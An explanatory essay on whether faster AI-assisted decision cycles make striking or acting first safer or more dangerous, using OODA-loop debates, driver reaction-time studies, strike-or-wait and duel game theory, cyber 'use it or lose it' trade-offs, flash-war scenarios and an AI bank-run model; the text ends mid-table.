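# Whether faster automated decisions raise or lower the risk of moving first

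## What moving first means and where a decision cycle spends its time

In many contests the order of moves matters as much as the moves themselves. A shop that announces its price first may win its rivals' customers, or it may give those rivals a price to undercut. An army that attacks first may destroy the weapons that threatened it, or start a war that the other side had not planned to fight. Game theorists, who study choices that depend on what others choose, worked on such problems long before computers played a part in them.

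Artificial intelligence software now trades shares, sifts radar and satellite data, suggests military targets and repairs other software, often much faster than people can. This shortens the time between seeing something and acting on it. Researchers disagree about whether that makes moving first safer or more dangerous. The first mover may be safer because its rivals have no time to respond, but it may also be in more danger if it acts on a misread signal or if its speed frightens others into striking early.

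### A driver brakes

A decision cycle is the sequence of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting that an actor repeats as the situation changes. The best-known version is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, devised for fighter pilots. Daniels (2021) discusses it in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*.

Braking a car is a familiar decision cycle that accident investigators have timed. A driver on a country road sees brake lights ahead (observing), works out that the car in front is stopping and not just slowing (interpreting), chooses to brake rather than swerve (deciding), and moves a foot to the pedal (acting). According to Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, the mental part takes 0.45 seconds on average, with nearly all drivers between 0.22 and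 0.58. Moving the foot takes another 0.15 to 0.3 seconds. Once the brakes are slowing the car by 5 metres per second every second, the minimum that UN rules require of an automatic emergency brake, stopping from 100 km/h takes more than five and a half seconds and about 77 metres.

Acting delay is the time from a decision to its effect, which here includes moving the foot to the pedal and braking over 77 metres. Interpretation delay is the time a person or machine needs to establish what a signal means with enough confidence to act. The two delays have different remedies. A computer that applies the brake itself removes the time spent moving the foot but doesn't shorten the 77 metres of braking.

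Much of a driver's reaction time can go into interpreting an event. Drivers who expect to brake take about 0.7 seconds in all, while surprised drivers take 1.0 to 1.5, according to figures that Paula and colleagues draw from a German review of 160 sources. The foot travels the same distance either way, so most of the extra time presumably goes into understanding what is happening. *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis of a Surround View Monitoring (SVM)-Based Pedestrian Detection* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.25 to 1.5 seconds as the usual average and adds that road designers allow 2.5 to cover slow drivers and odd situations. A good warning can give drivers some of that understanding in advance. *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* (Bauder, Paula and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 people in a simulator, some of whom received a radio warning of a broken-down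 car hidden behind a bend. With such warnings, braking reactions averaged 0.69 seconds, compared with the 0.8 to 1.3 that accident experts normally assume. The comparison is loose because these drivers were young and had a quiet road in good weather.

Time spent interpreting a situation can also be recorded as time spent acting. Paula and colleagues staged a "phantom braking" in the same simulator, in which the car's emergency system wrongly classified a turning vehicle as an obstacle and braked hard with a truck close behind. The driver could cancel the braking only by pressing the accelerator. Seven of the 32 drivers did so before the car stopped. Once their foot had begun to move, they took 1.09 seconds on average to press the pedal, several times the normal figure. Five of them hesitated over the pedal, and in the most extreme case the foot went back and forth between accelerator and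 brake for two seconds. They were slow because they were still working out what the car was doing, not because their legs moved more slowly. Seven people are too few for a reliable average, but a slow action, by a driver or an organisation, may likewise reflect time spent on interpretation rather than slow execution.

Automation can also lengthen the human part of the decision cycle. In a driving simulator, when a car that was steering itself drifted out of its lane in a bend, drivers took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to steer back, compared with a standard range of 0.6 to 1.2 seconds for manual driving. Of these 31 drivers, 29 had taken their hands off the wheel.

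States and companies go through the same phases over minutes or weeks, with many people involved. Daniels doubts that a model made for one pilot applies to a whole chain of command, where every unit works at its own pace. He also points out that the quickest decision is not necessarily the best, since a well-timed move can beat an early one.

### First movers and their exposure

A first mover is the actor who takes a consequential step before others do. The step need not be hostile. A state that strikes first is a first mover, and so are a dealer who posts a price at which anyone may trade, an investor who withdraws money from a fund before other investors, and a defender who ships a fix for a security hole before attackers have used it.

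A first mover takes on exposure, meaning the loss it should expect from having moved. Exposure arises because the mover may be wrong, the other side may respond, or the mover may be unable to withdraw. Mistakes often start with a false alarm, a signal that an event has happened when it has not.

| First mover | Being wrong | Being answered | Being unable to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state that strikes | The attack it feared was a false alarm | Surviving forces hit back | Nobody can call a missile home |
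| A dealer who posts a price | News has already made the price out of date | A quicker trader deals at the old price | The cancellation arrives too late |
| An investor who withdraws | The fund was sound | Others follow, and prices fall before the sale is complete | Buying back in costs more than staying would have |
| A defender who ships a fix | The fix breaks machines that worked | Attackers study the fix, find the hole and use it on machines that lack the fix | A machine that no longer starts cannot fetch the correction |

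The phantom braking combined all three in a few seconds. The system was wrong about the obstacle, the truck behind kept approaching, and 25 of the 32 drivers failed to override the braking. Sixteen of the drivers had read beforehand how to override it, but they did no better than the rest.

The effect of speed on exposure depends partly on who becomes faster. A speed-up can be one-sided, where only one actor becomes faster, or shared, where all rivals do. Suppose one side completes a decision cycle in 10 minutes and its rival takes 20, a lead of 10 minutes. If only the faster side halves its time, the lead grows to 15 minutes. If both halve their times, the lead shrinks to 5 minutes, and each side has half as long to check what it has seen.

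### The strike-or-wait game

Exposure is only half of the comparison, because waiting has a price as well. The simplest way to set the two against each other is a game in which each of two sides either strikes or waits, without seeing the other's choice. The entries are the costs to one side:

| | The rival waits | The rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| This side waits | 0 | S |
| This side strikes | F | M |

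If neither side strikes, neither loses anything. A side that strikes a peaceful rival suffers a loss F, which includes its losses in the attack, any retaliation the rival can still carry out, and the end of peace. A side that waits while its rival strikes suffers a loss S. If both strike, each suffers a loss M. S is greater than M, meaning that a side that will be attacked anyway loses less if it attacks too.

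Let p be the probability, as this side sees it, that the rival will strike. The expected costs are then:

cost of waiting = p × S

cost of striking = p × M + (1 − p) × F

Striking is the better choice once waiting costs more, that is, when p × S > p × M + (1 − p) × F. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (F + S − M) > F, so the strike threshold is

p* = F / (F + S − M)

F is the loss from a strike that turns out to have been needless, and S − M is the loss avoided by a strike that turns out to have been needed. The larger F is relative to S − M, the surer a side must be before it attacks.

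With F = 20, S = 100 and M = 60, the threshold is 20/60, or one third. If a new technology makes this side faster and that speed reduces the attacker's losses from a first strike, for example by letting it find and hit more of the rival's weapons before they can move, F might fall to 10. The threshold would then drop to 10/50, or 0.2, and a weaker suspicion would be enough to make attack the better choice. If speed instead helps a victim survive, for example because earlier warning gets aircraft off the ground, S might fall to 80, which would raise the threshold to 20/40, or 0.5.

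The same technology can do either. Software that sorts sensor data may guide missiles, and it may also serve a warning centre. If it does both, so that F = 10 and S = 80, the threshold returns to 10/30, or one third. These numbers are invented, but Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) also see possible effects in both directions. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, they expect that automation could give leaders more time in a crisis, and that fighting at machine speed could raise the risk of unintended escalation.

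Ellsberg (1960) called such a threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, written at the RAND Corporation. He assumed that striking first would be equally harmful to the striker whether or not the rival was about to attack, which makes M equal to F and reduces the formula to F/S. He described the framework as at most "a machine for asking useful questions".

The formula has no term for time, but faster action changes the costs F, S and M, and faster or better interpretation changes p. Suppose an alarm leads a side to put p at 0.25, and ten minutes of checking would reveal a fault in the radar. A side with a threshold of one third waits and learns of the fault, while a side with a threshold of 0.2 already has reason to strike. Ellsberg saw the danger that, when the critical risk is low, an attack could look rational on very ambiguous evidence of the kind any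 warning system produces from time to time.

Ellsberg also looked at how far a side is from the threshold, measured as the gap between the cost of striking and the cost of waiting. With the costs used above, the gap is F − p × (F + S − M). At p = 0.1 it is 14 with the original numbers, 5 with the lower cost of striking first and 16 with the better protected victim. All three favour waiting, but a side with a gap of 5 has less room for a mistaken estimate or a sudden change in its fortunes, and he expected it to take less care over accidents, false alarms and hasty decisions.

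### Two different risks

A first strike can become less risky for the striker while the situation becomes more dangerous for both sides. Suppose one side estimates p at 0.25. With the original values, its expected loss is 25 if it waits and 30 if it strikes, so it waits. When F falls to 10, the expected loss from striking drops to 22.5, so it strikes. But if the rival never meant to attack, neither side would have lost anything without the new technology. With it, the striker loses 10 and the rival loses 100. If both sides have the lower F and the same mistaken fear, both attack and each loses 60.

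If one side can strike first with smaller losses, that also tends to lower the other side's threshold, because a more effective attack means a worse outcome for whoever waits. If the rival's S rises from 100 to 120, the rival's threshold falls from one third to a quarter. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to place unprotected American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could easily destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would add little to the losses it would suffer if it struck first. But they would make an American first strike more effective and waiting more dangerous for the Soviet Union, so both countries' thresholds would fall.

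The two sides' beliefs can then reinforce each other. Each side knows that the other now needs less provocation, so each raises its estimate of p, and each knows that the other has done so. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether fear could compound this way even between two players who reason correctly throughout. Such fear produces preemption, which is moving first because one expects the other side to move soon.

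*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) separates two motives for attack between equally armed groups. In terms of the game's costs, the predatory motive, the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent, is −F, and the preemptive motive, the gain from attacking an opponent who attacks anyway, is S − M. When both groups know exactly what peace is worth, only the predatory motive counts, and peace can last as long as F is not negative. When each group has its own estimate of that worth and the estimates differ even slightly, the preemptive motive counts as well. Peace then lasts only if F is greater than S − M, which is the same as a strike threshold above one half.

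This standard is hard to meet. The original numbers give a threshold of one third, which falls short even though neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful rival. When striking first has a smaller downside for the attacker, the threshold is 0.2, which falls further short. When the victim is better protected, it is 0.5, exactly at the cutoff.

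## The view that speed protects the first mover

In the strike-or-wait game, each side chooses once, without seeing what the other does. People who believe that speed protects the first mover usually picture a different contest, in which fighting has started or soon will and both sides keep watching and responding. The side with the shorter decision cycle can act again while its opponent is still working out how to respond to the first move, so the opponent's response no longer fits the situation when it comes.

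### Boyd's argument

John Boyd took this idea from air combat and extended it to war in general. Slightly East of New (2010), a blog about his work, published an annotated set of his slides. The cases behind his argument include American F-86 fighters against MiG-15s in the Korean War, a 1974 contest between two prototype fighters, Israel's raid on Entebbe airport in 1976 and Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The aircraft gave him the idea of "fast transients", quick changes from one manoeuvre to another. He summed up the lesson on one slide: "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives."

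In a simple chase, the faster pilot's advantage grows with each turn. Suppose a pilot changes course every three seconds, and the pilot behind needs four seconds to notice a change, understand it and turn. The pursuer's first turn comes one second after the target has left the course he is trying to match, and his second comes two seconds too late. Boyd also argued in his slides that a side with a faster tempo looks ambiguous and unpredictable to its opponent, which creates confusion. The confused opponent takes longer to interpret the next move, so he falls further behind.

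On this view, speed mainly reduces the risk that others will respond to the first move. It can also reduce the risk of being unable to withdraw, since a fast actor may correct a mistake before anyone exploits it, as when a dealer cancels an outdated price in time. It does less to reduce the risk of being wrong in the first place.

### AI-assisted command

Supporters of military AI hope to give whole command systems the lead that Boyd wanted for pilots. Michael Raska, a military scholar in Singapore, sets out the case in RSIS's *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025). In his account, drones, satellites and radar collect data, software combines it and identifies threats, other software recommends a response, and automated systems carry it out with little human input. His main example is Ukraine, where he reports that AI analyses drone footage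 in seconds, while human operators would need hours, and that Ukrainian forces can often strike before Russian forces respond. He gives no figures on how often this happens or how many targets were correctly identified.

Raska expects the human share of the decision cycle to shrink over the next two decades. Systems would intercept hypersonic missiles under rules that people had set beforehand, and groups of uncrewed aircraft would manoeuvre faster than an enemy could detect or counter them. Missile defence is probably the best case for this view, because a missile can hit its target before a commander approves the interception. The case is weaker where the target might be a civilian, and Raska himself warns that systems may misidentify targets and that enemies may feed the software decoys or false data.

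Officials share some of this optimism. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, which the American think tank produced with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, predicts that AI will make military operations faster, larger and more autonomous. But it also predicts more uncertainty and warns that compressed timelines can impair the judgement of the people meant to benefit from them.

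### Pace or understanding

Boyd's followers disagree about whether he recommended speed at all. He left them plenty of room to disagree because, according to the foreword to Marine Corps University's edition of his lectures, he wrote one short piece and published nothing formally in his lifetime. His ideas spread through hours-long briefings, and Air University Press collected them in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018) two decades after he died.

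Slightly East of New's *Practitioner's notebook, May 2018* (2018) acknowledges that the slide that best supports the case for raw speed comes from a briefing Boyd began giving in 1987. The slide appears to say that operating at a faster tempo will disorient an opponent. The blogger, whom Boyd used to telephone to try out phrasings, objects that it actually says "the ability to operate" at a faster tempo. The difference matters because a pilot who can turn faster can also choose to hold his course until a turn would do the most damage.

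The phrase "OODA loop" is of little help. Slightly East of New's *Influence strategies* counts 319 slides that Boyd made before his last briefing and finds the phrase alone on only five pages, never defined. Elsewhere he almost always wrote of operating "inside" an opponent's loop. He first defined the loop on paper in *The Essence of Winning and Losing*, finished in January 1996.

The sketch in that last briefing, which Air University reproduces, puts orientation at the center. Culture, inherited traits, past experience, new information and the person's own analysis all feed into it. Arrows marked "implicit guidance and control" run from orientation directly to observation and to action, meaning that what people already understand guides what they look for and can let them act without a separate decision. Drivers who expect to brake react sooner than surprised drivers for much the same reason.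 On this reading, speed comes mostly from understanding the situation well.

Supporters of the simpler reading can reply that the sketch came very late. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd was still describing a plain sequence in 1989, in which people observe, orient, decide and then act. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* offers a third reading, that Boyd aimed to break the connections between the parts of an enemy force so that they no longer worked together. A faster tempo is one way to do that, but cutting a communications link might also work.

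A separate criticism is that Boyd had in mind a contest between two pilots in roughly equal circumstances. Daniels points out that talk of outpacing an adversary's loop assumes that the adversary thinks as we do and has similar information. A commander can also go through his own cycle so quickly that he loses track of what the other side is doing, and the more he values speed, the more damage a corrupted observation can do. These objections are strongest for national strategy, where governments may want different things and may not agree that they are in a contest. They are weaker for missile interception, where there are few inputs and both sides know what the other is trying to do.

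### The duel of timing

Game theory separates acting quickly from understanding quickly in "games of timing", which mathematicians at the RAND Corporation studied between 1948 and 1952. The standard example is a duel in which two people walk towards each other, each with one bullet, and both become more accurate as they get closer. Firing early risks a miss, but waiting gives the other duellist a chance to fire first.

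In the noisy version, each hears the other's shot. If one fires and misses, the other can walk right up and cannot miss. Aldous and Bruss (2023), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, give the solution for duellists of unequal skill. Let a and b be the accuracies of duellists A and B at some moment. If A fires then, A wins with probability a. If B fires then, A wins whenever B misses, which has probability 1 − b. A therefore prefers firing to being fired at when a > 1 − b, or

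a + b > 1

B's comparison gives the same condition. Each duellist would rather let the other fire first until their accuracies add up to 1, and would rather fire first after that. So both plan to fire when a + b = 1.

Time t runs from 0 at the start to 1 when the duellists meet. The table shows what happens if one or both become accurate twice as fast.

| A's accuracy at time t | B's accuracy at time t | Time of the shot | A's chance of winning |
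|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2t | t | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2t | 2t | 1/4 | 1/2 |

If only A improves, A's chance of winning rises from one half to two thirds, and B has to act earlier, when its accuracy is one third. If both improve, the shot comes in half the time and neither gains an advantage. The duel therefore supports the case for speed only when one side alone gets faster.

A has the advantage because it becomes accurate sooner, and it keeps that advantage even if B fires first. If A fires at t = 1/3, it hits with probability 2/3. If B fires first at that moment, B misses with probability 2/3, and A then wins for certain.

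Acting faster is worth less, because a duellist can offset a known acting delay by deciding earlier. Suppose that A, one of two equal duellists, needs 0.1 units of time to raise his arm. He can start at t = 0.4 and be ready at 0.5. If B fires in the meantime and misses, A holds his fire and keeps walking. His chance of winning is still one half, so a faster arm would gain him nothing.

This works only if A can still stop. Suppose instead that the delay is in the pistol, which goes off 0.1 units after he pulls the trigger. He pulls at 0.4 to fire at 0.5, and B shoots just before 0.5. B hits half the time. When B misses, A's pistol still fires at 0.5 and hits half the time, although waiting would have given him a certain hit. A's chance of winning drops to one in four. RAND's researchers were interested in such delays early on. In *The Duel with Time of Flight Not Zero*, Quade (1949) analysed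 a duel in which shots take time to arrive.

*A Single-Shot Noisy Duel with Detection Uncertainty* (1971) models a situation closer to Boyd's idea of acting before the opponent has understood what is happening. One duellist, Red, sees the other, Blue, from the start. Blue detects Red only at some random distance, and Red never learns when that has happened. If Red could be sure that Blue had not seen him, he would keep walking toward Blue until he could not miss, so understanding the situation first would let him fire later. He fires sooner because Blue may already have noticed him.

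### Misjudged rivals and silent shots

The results so far assume that each duellist knows how good the other is. Aldous and Bruss also consider duellists who know their own skill but misjudge their rival's. In their example, accuracy equals a skill number divided by the distance, so two duellists with skills of 10 should fire at 20 paces, where each has an accuracy of one half. If A wrongly believes that B's skill is 20, A plans to fire at 30 paces, where his accuracy and his chance of winning are both one third. If A underrates B instead, and B judges correctly, B fires at 20 paces and A's chance of winning stays at one half.

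Aldous and Bruss conclude that a duellist would like his opponent to overrate him, since the opponent will then shoot too early and probably miss. A military that exaggerates the speed of its AI might hope for the same effect. But one of the duellists has to lose in any case, whereas two states may never fight unless one frightens the other into it. The duel can be used to study how speed affects the odds in a fight, but not whether speed makes a fight more likely.

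Hearing the other side's shot also matters. In the silent duel neither side knows whether the other has fired, so nobody can wait for a miss and then walk up for a certain hit. A duellist with a fixed plan is in trouble as well, because a rival who guessed it would fire slightly earlier. Each therefore has to choose the moment at random. Alpern and Howard (2017), in *A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize*, give the solution for equally skilled players. If a is a player's accuracy when he fires, the probability density of a is

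1 / (4a³), for a between 1/3 and 1

Under this plan each player hits half the time overall. The prize is 1, and it goes to the player who hits from further away, or is split equally if both miss. A player who fires at an accuracy of one third wins with probability 1/3. If he misses, he gets half the prize when his rival also misses, which is worth 1/4 on average. His average payoff is therefore 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2. A player who waits until he cannot miss also averages 1/2, since he wins only if his rival has missed. Firing at any moment in between gives the same average, while firing at an accuracy below one third gives less.

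Players are more likely to fire early when they cannot hear a rival's shot. In the noisy duel between equals, both wait until their accuracy reaches one half. In the silent duel, each fires before that point with probability 5/8. With more rivals, the earliest shots come even sooner. When four players share the prize if all of them miss, firing starts at an accuracy of one fifth. Alpern and Howard suggest a research tournament as one application. Each team gets a single attempt and picks how hard a problem to try without knowing what the others have picked, so it cannot wait to see whether its rivals fail.

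### Why a fast actor can afford to wait

In cyber conflict, an attacker who waits may find that his weapon no longer works. Attack software often depends on a particular flaw in the target's systems, and the defender may remove the flaw with an update, sometimes without knowing that anyone planned to use it. This gives attackers a reason to strike while they still can, which is known as the "use it or lose it" problem. They also have a reason to break into networks and plant tools long before they need them, since a cyber operation can take much longer to prepare than a missile strike.

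In cyber operations, speed might make early action less attractive. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, argues that attackers who expect AI to get them into a network quickly and reliably have less need to stockpile tools, because they can build them when needed. In a crisis, they would also have less reason to plant tools in a rival's networks. That could matter a good deal, because a defender who discovers such a tool often cannot tell whether it is meant for spying or destruction, and may assume the worst.

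A small calculation shows the trade-off. Let U be the value of using a tool now and V the higher value of using it later, when it would matter most. Let c be the probability that the defender closes the hole before then, and r the probability that the attacker can find a replacement in time. Waiting is worth

V × (1 − c × (1 − r))

In an invented example, an attacker's tool is worth 60 if he uses it now and 100 if he uses it later, but there is a 50% chance that it will stop working before then. If he cannot replace it, waiting is worth 50 on average, so he uses it now. If AI gives him an 80% chance of replacing it, waiting is worth 90, so he holds off. AI has then made him more capable but less likely to strike now. The calculation leaves out retaliation, which would be another reason to wait.

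Lohn recognises that defenders' use of AI may reverse this effect. Suppose AI helps them find and fix flaws so quickly that c rises to 0.9, while better defences reduce the attacker's chance of a replacement to 0.3. Waiting is then worth 37, so the attacker again uses the tool immediately. The pressure to use tools immediately falls only if attackers can replace them faster than defenders make them useless. Lohn calls his assessments preliminary and uncertain, and he bases them on existing arguments about cyber conflict without measuring what attackers do.

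The argument also applies only to some attackers. A state that wants the option to shut down a power grid might leave the grid alone if it could get in within hours. A spy service would still want to be inside to collect information every day. Criminals usually want their money as soon as possible and have little use for an option to attack later.

The attacker's patience also doesn't necessarily make the defender feel safer. Tools planted in a network are one of the few technical signs of a coming attack that the network's owner might find. An attacker who can prepare at the last minute leaves fewer such signs, and Lohn expects warning times to shrink if AI shortens the preparation. Defenders could still watch for political signs, such as public threats or troop movements, which AI is less likely to speed up.

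## The view that speed endangers the first mover

An attacker who can prepare within hours has less reason to hurry. But his rival may see only that he could strike at any moment, and may decide to strike first. Such fear is an old cause of war. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, trace this idea to Thucydides and to Thomas Hobbes, who held that people attack for gain, safety and reputation.

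People who think speed endangers the first mover mainly worry about attacks launched for self-protection. They argue that a faster weapon can leave its owner worse off, because rivals respond to what the weapon could do. They also argue that fast decisions leave too little time to catch a mistake.

### The burglar downstairs

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes a man who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

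Schelling examined whether correct reasoning alone could make such fear grow. He gave each side a known chance of attacking even when it should not, perhaps because its leaders are irrational or because someone launches a missile by mistake. With the original costs of the strike-or-wait game (F = 20, S = 100 and M = 60), a side strikes if it thinks the chance that its rival will attack is more than one third. If each side has a 10% chance of making such an attack, neither has a reason to strike, and each can see that the other has no reason either, so the fear does not grow.

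If one side has a 40% chance of attacking, its rival strikes in self-defence. The first side expects this and strikes too, since it would lose 60 by attacking and 100 by waiting, so war is certain. In this version of the game, fear either changes nothing or makes both sides attack, and never produces a smaller increase in risk, such as from 10% to 20%.

Schelling used a different scale, on which peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack is worth h, an attack by both sides is worth 0 and being the victim of a surprise attack is worth −h. Peace lasts if each side's chance of a mistaken attack is below 1 − h, a threshold that falls as surprise attacks become more effective. This is the same threshold as F / (F + S − M), because F is 1 − h, S is 1 + h and M is 1 when measured as losses compared with peace.

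A fast weapon can therefore hurt its owner. With the original values, a side that faces a 25% risk of attack waits, but it strikes once a faster weapon cuts its F to 10 and its threshold to 0.2. If both sides know that the 25% is the rival's chance of attacking by mistake, the rival can do the same calculation, so it expects an attack and strikes as well. Each side loses 60, and the side with the new weapon would have been better off without it.

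Schelling drew the same lesson from a similar example, arguing that a side in this position should visibly weaken its own ability to surprise its rival. He compared the two sides to business partners who don't quite trust each other and each keep a padlock on the shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. The result depends on each side knowing the other's potential losses and risks, which governments usually try to hide.

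Schelling also let the two sides take turns. If each turn carries a 1% chance of a mistaken attack, the risk of at least one mistake passes one third after 41 turns, so a side that expects its rival to have that many turns attacks at the start. At one turn a day, 41 turns take about six weeks, while at one turn a second they take less than a minute. On this account, faster decisions are more dangerous only if each extra decision adds its own chance of error. If the risk is fixed for the crisis as a whole, dividing the crisis into more turns makes no difference.

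### How a small fear grows

Frightened people don't always calculate. In Schelling's example of a man confronting a burglar, if the burglar's hand shakes, the man becomes more nervous and more likely to shoot, and the burglar can see that too. Schelling found that this kind of fear can grow step by step, and that a warning system can produce the same effect between two sides that do calculate.

A warning system can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or the reverse. Unless the system improves, reducing one kind of mistake increases the other. A side that becomes more afraid will act on weaker evidence, which makes it less likely to miss an attack but more likely to attack because of a seagull. Its rival is then in greater danger and acts on weaker evidence too.

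A simple calculation shows how far this can go. Let each side start with a 5% chance of attacking by mistake. In every round, each looks at the other's latest chance, p, and adjusts its own to

0.05 + k × p

where k measures how strongly it reacts.

| Round | Chance of attack if k = 0.6 | Chance of attack if k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 8% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 11.5% | 20.5% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 34.3% |

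The chance starts at 5%, which is the risk of an accident. With the weaker reaction, it levels off at 12.5% and both sides keep waiting. With the stronger reaction, it passes 20% in the fourth round and one third in the tenth, so a side with a threshold of 20% would attack deliberately after four rounds, and a side with a threshold of one third would do so after ten.

Speed can make this worse in two ways. A weapon that lowers the threshold reduces the number of rounds before someone strikes, and faster sensors and software shorten each round. A side with a threshold of 0.2 has four days to telephone the other capital if each round takes a day, but only 40 seconds if each round takes ten seconds.

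These values of k are invented, and real reactions may even be the opposite. Schelling pointed out that a more alert rival is also harder to surprise, so a mistaken attack on it would do the attacker more harm. A side might therefore demand stronger evidence before it acts.

When fear spreads, both sides would gain by agreeing to make their alarms less sensitive. Schelling doubted that they could enforce such an agreement, because an alarm's sensitivity depends largely on instructions that outsiders can't see, such as how long to wait and how sure to be.

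In *The Politics of Speed* (United Nations University, 2026), the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, describes a version with AI on both sides. One side's software estimates a 70% chance of aggression, and its forces take up a defensive position. The other side's software classifies this as a sign of an imminent attack, and the two systems then confirm each other's forecasts. Marwala gives no real case of this. The loop is also almost unnecessary in his example, because a side with a threshold of one third would already strike at 70%. It matters more when the initial suspicion is too weak to justify an attack.

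### Deciding before the crisis

A government that fears it could lose a war in minutes may decide its response beforehand. It can plan to launch on warning, firing when sensors report an attack but before anything has landed. It can also delegate authority so that officers or machines may fire without further approval. Either choice lets the government respond sooner but leaves less time to discover a false alarm.

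In *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a talk that shares its title with his 2019 journal article, Horowitz examines the greater speed of autonomous weapons and the loss of human control over battlefield choices. The two are connected because a state that needs to act faster than people can has a reason to take people out of the decision.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes a Cold War precedent in missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target. These missiles greatly increased the fear of a first strike, and with it the pressure to launch within the 10 to 30 minutes before enemy warheads arrived.

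Launching on warning gives some protection, because a rival who expects to hit empty silos gains less from striking first. Suppose the policy raises the rival's F from 20 to 30, and so its threshold from one third to about 0.43, but also doubles the chance of a mistaken launch from 5% to 10%. The rival is now further from wanting to attack, but its expected loss from waiting has doubled from 5 to 10. The policy makes a deliberate war less likely and an accidental one more likely, and which effect is larger depends on how often the warning system makes mistakes.

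Horowitz and colleagues expect risky automation to appeal most to states that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. They also warn that such systems often cope badly with situations their designers didn't foresee, and that operators may trust a system's output over their own judgement in a crisis. If they are right, the states whose nuclear forces are most vulnerable would also have the least reliable safeguards.

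Competition may weaken the restraint of other states as well. Altmann and Sauer quote Bob Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only where events move faster than human reactions, as in cyber or electronic warfare. He conceded that the United States might have to reconsider if a rival were more willing to delegate.

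People can also lose control without any formal delegation. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) distinguishes weapons for which a person selects the target from weapons that select their own targets but that a person can override. As reaction times shrink, the person becomes a liability with both. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini similarly argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that even when software only advises, a commander who has little time and can't see how it reached its recommendation may have little real influence over a decision that is formally his.

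AI probably adds to these pressures more than it creates them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, argues that AI is unlikely to transform strategy by itself but likely to reinforce the destabilising effects of other advanced weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists speed as one worry alongside accidents and machine miscalculation.

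### Flash wars

A "flash war" would be an escalation between automated forces too fast for people to stop. The name comes from flash crashes, sudden collapses in share prices such as the one in May 2010.

Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of autonomous aircraft close to each other during a political crisis. Each swarm must react within a fraction of a second to signs of an attack, because a swarm that waits may not survive. A sensor mistakes a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket. One swarm takes evasive action or fires, the other responds, and fighting begins before anyone has looked at the sensor's image. Adversaries can't test how their systems will behave together, so neither could discover the problem beforehand.

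Ordinary software already gets into loops of this kind. In April 2011, the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million before one of the sellers stepped in. The price took weeks to get that high, so people had time to intervene but failed to notice. This suggests that automation can remove human supervision even when events move slowly.

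Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, has done much to spread the idea of a flash war. In Foreign Policy (2018), he pointed out that stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which stop trading in a share when its price moves too fast, and that battlefields have nothing similar. An exchange can impose a pause because it has authority over the traders, but Altmann and Sauer note that no such authority exists over states. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre described the pressure on each side to speed up because the other has done so, and said that nobody has a good answer for how to end a war that machines are fighting at superhuman speed.

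Altmann and Sauer base this argument on analogies with markets and Cold War false alarms, and don't describe a case in which two autonomous forces escalated against each other. They also limit the claim to rivals who both have such weapons, because the loop requires each side's weapons to react to the other's. Chassang and Padro i Miquel likewise find that unequal military strength can help keep the peace when each side is unsure what the other will do.

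A different danger arises when one side has an advantage in swarms. Swarms put none of their owner's soldiers at risk, could be cheap, and are hard to stop because they can attack from many directions at once. Altmann and Sauer think this gives the owner a stronger incentive to attack first, even without a false alarm. In the strike-or-wait game, that owner has a lower F.

### Investors who always get out

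Financial markets offer a more exact model of how fast players can harm one another. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, consider investors who must decide after a shock whether to stay or to run by selling or withdrawing their money. Running pays 0. Staying costs c and earns b if there is no crisis. With c = 4 and b = 10, an investor who stays gains 6 if the system survives and loses 4 if it doesn't. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run is at least θ, the system's strength.

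Suppose first that everyone who runs gets out. Each investor has a slightly different estimate of the system's strength and runs if the estimate is low enough. The investor who is exactly undecided doesn't know how many others will run, and in this model he treats every share between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance that fewer than θ of the investors run is therefore θ, and his expected gain from staying is

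θ × b − c

This equals 0, the value of running, when θ = c/b. With these numbers, a system collapses if its strength is below 0.4 and survives if it is above 0.4.

People are often too slow to get out. In the model, a person who runs succeeds with probability p, while an AI investor always succeeds. A person whose attempt fails ends up in the same position as someone who stayed. If AI investors make up a share m of the market and everyone runs, the share that gets out is (1 − m)p + m. The threshold for a crisis becomes

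θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − m)p + m]

With c/b = 0.4 and p = 0.5, the results are:

| AI's share of investors | Share that gets out if all run | Crisis if strength is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.3 |
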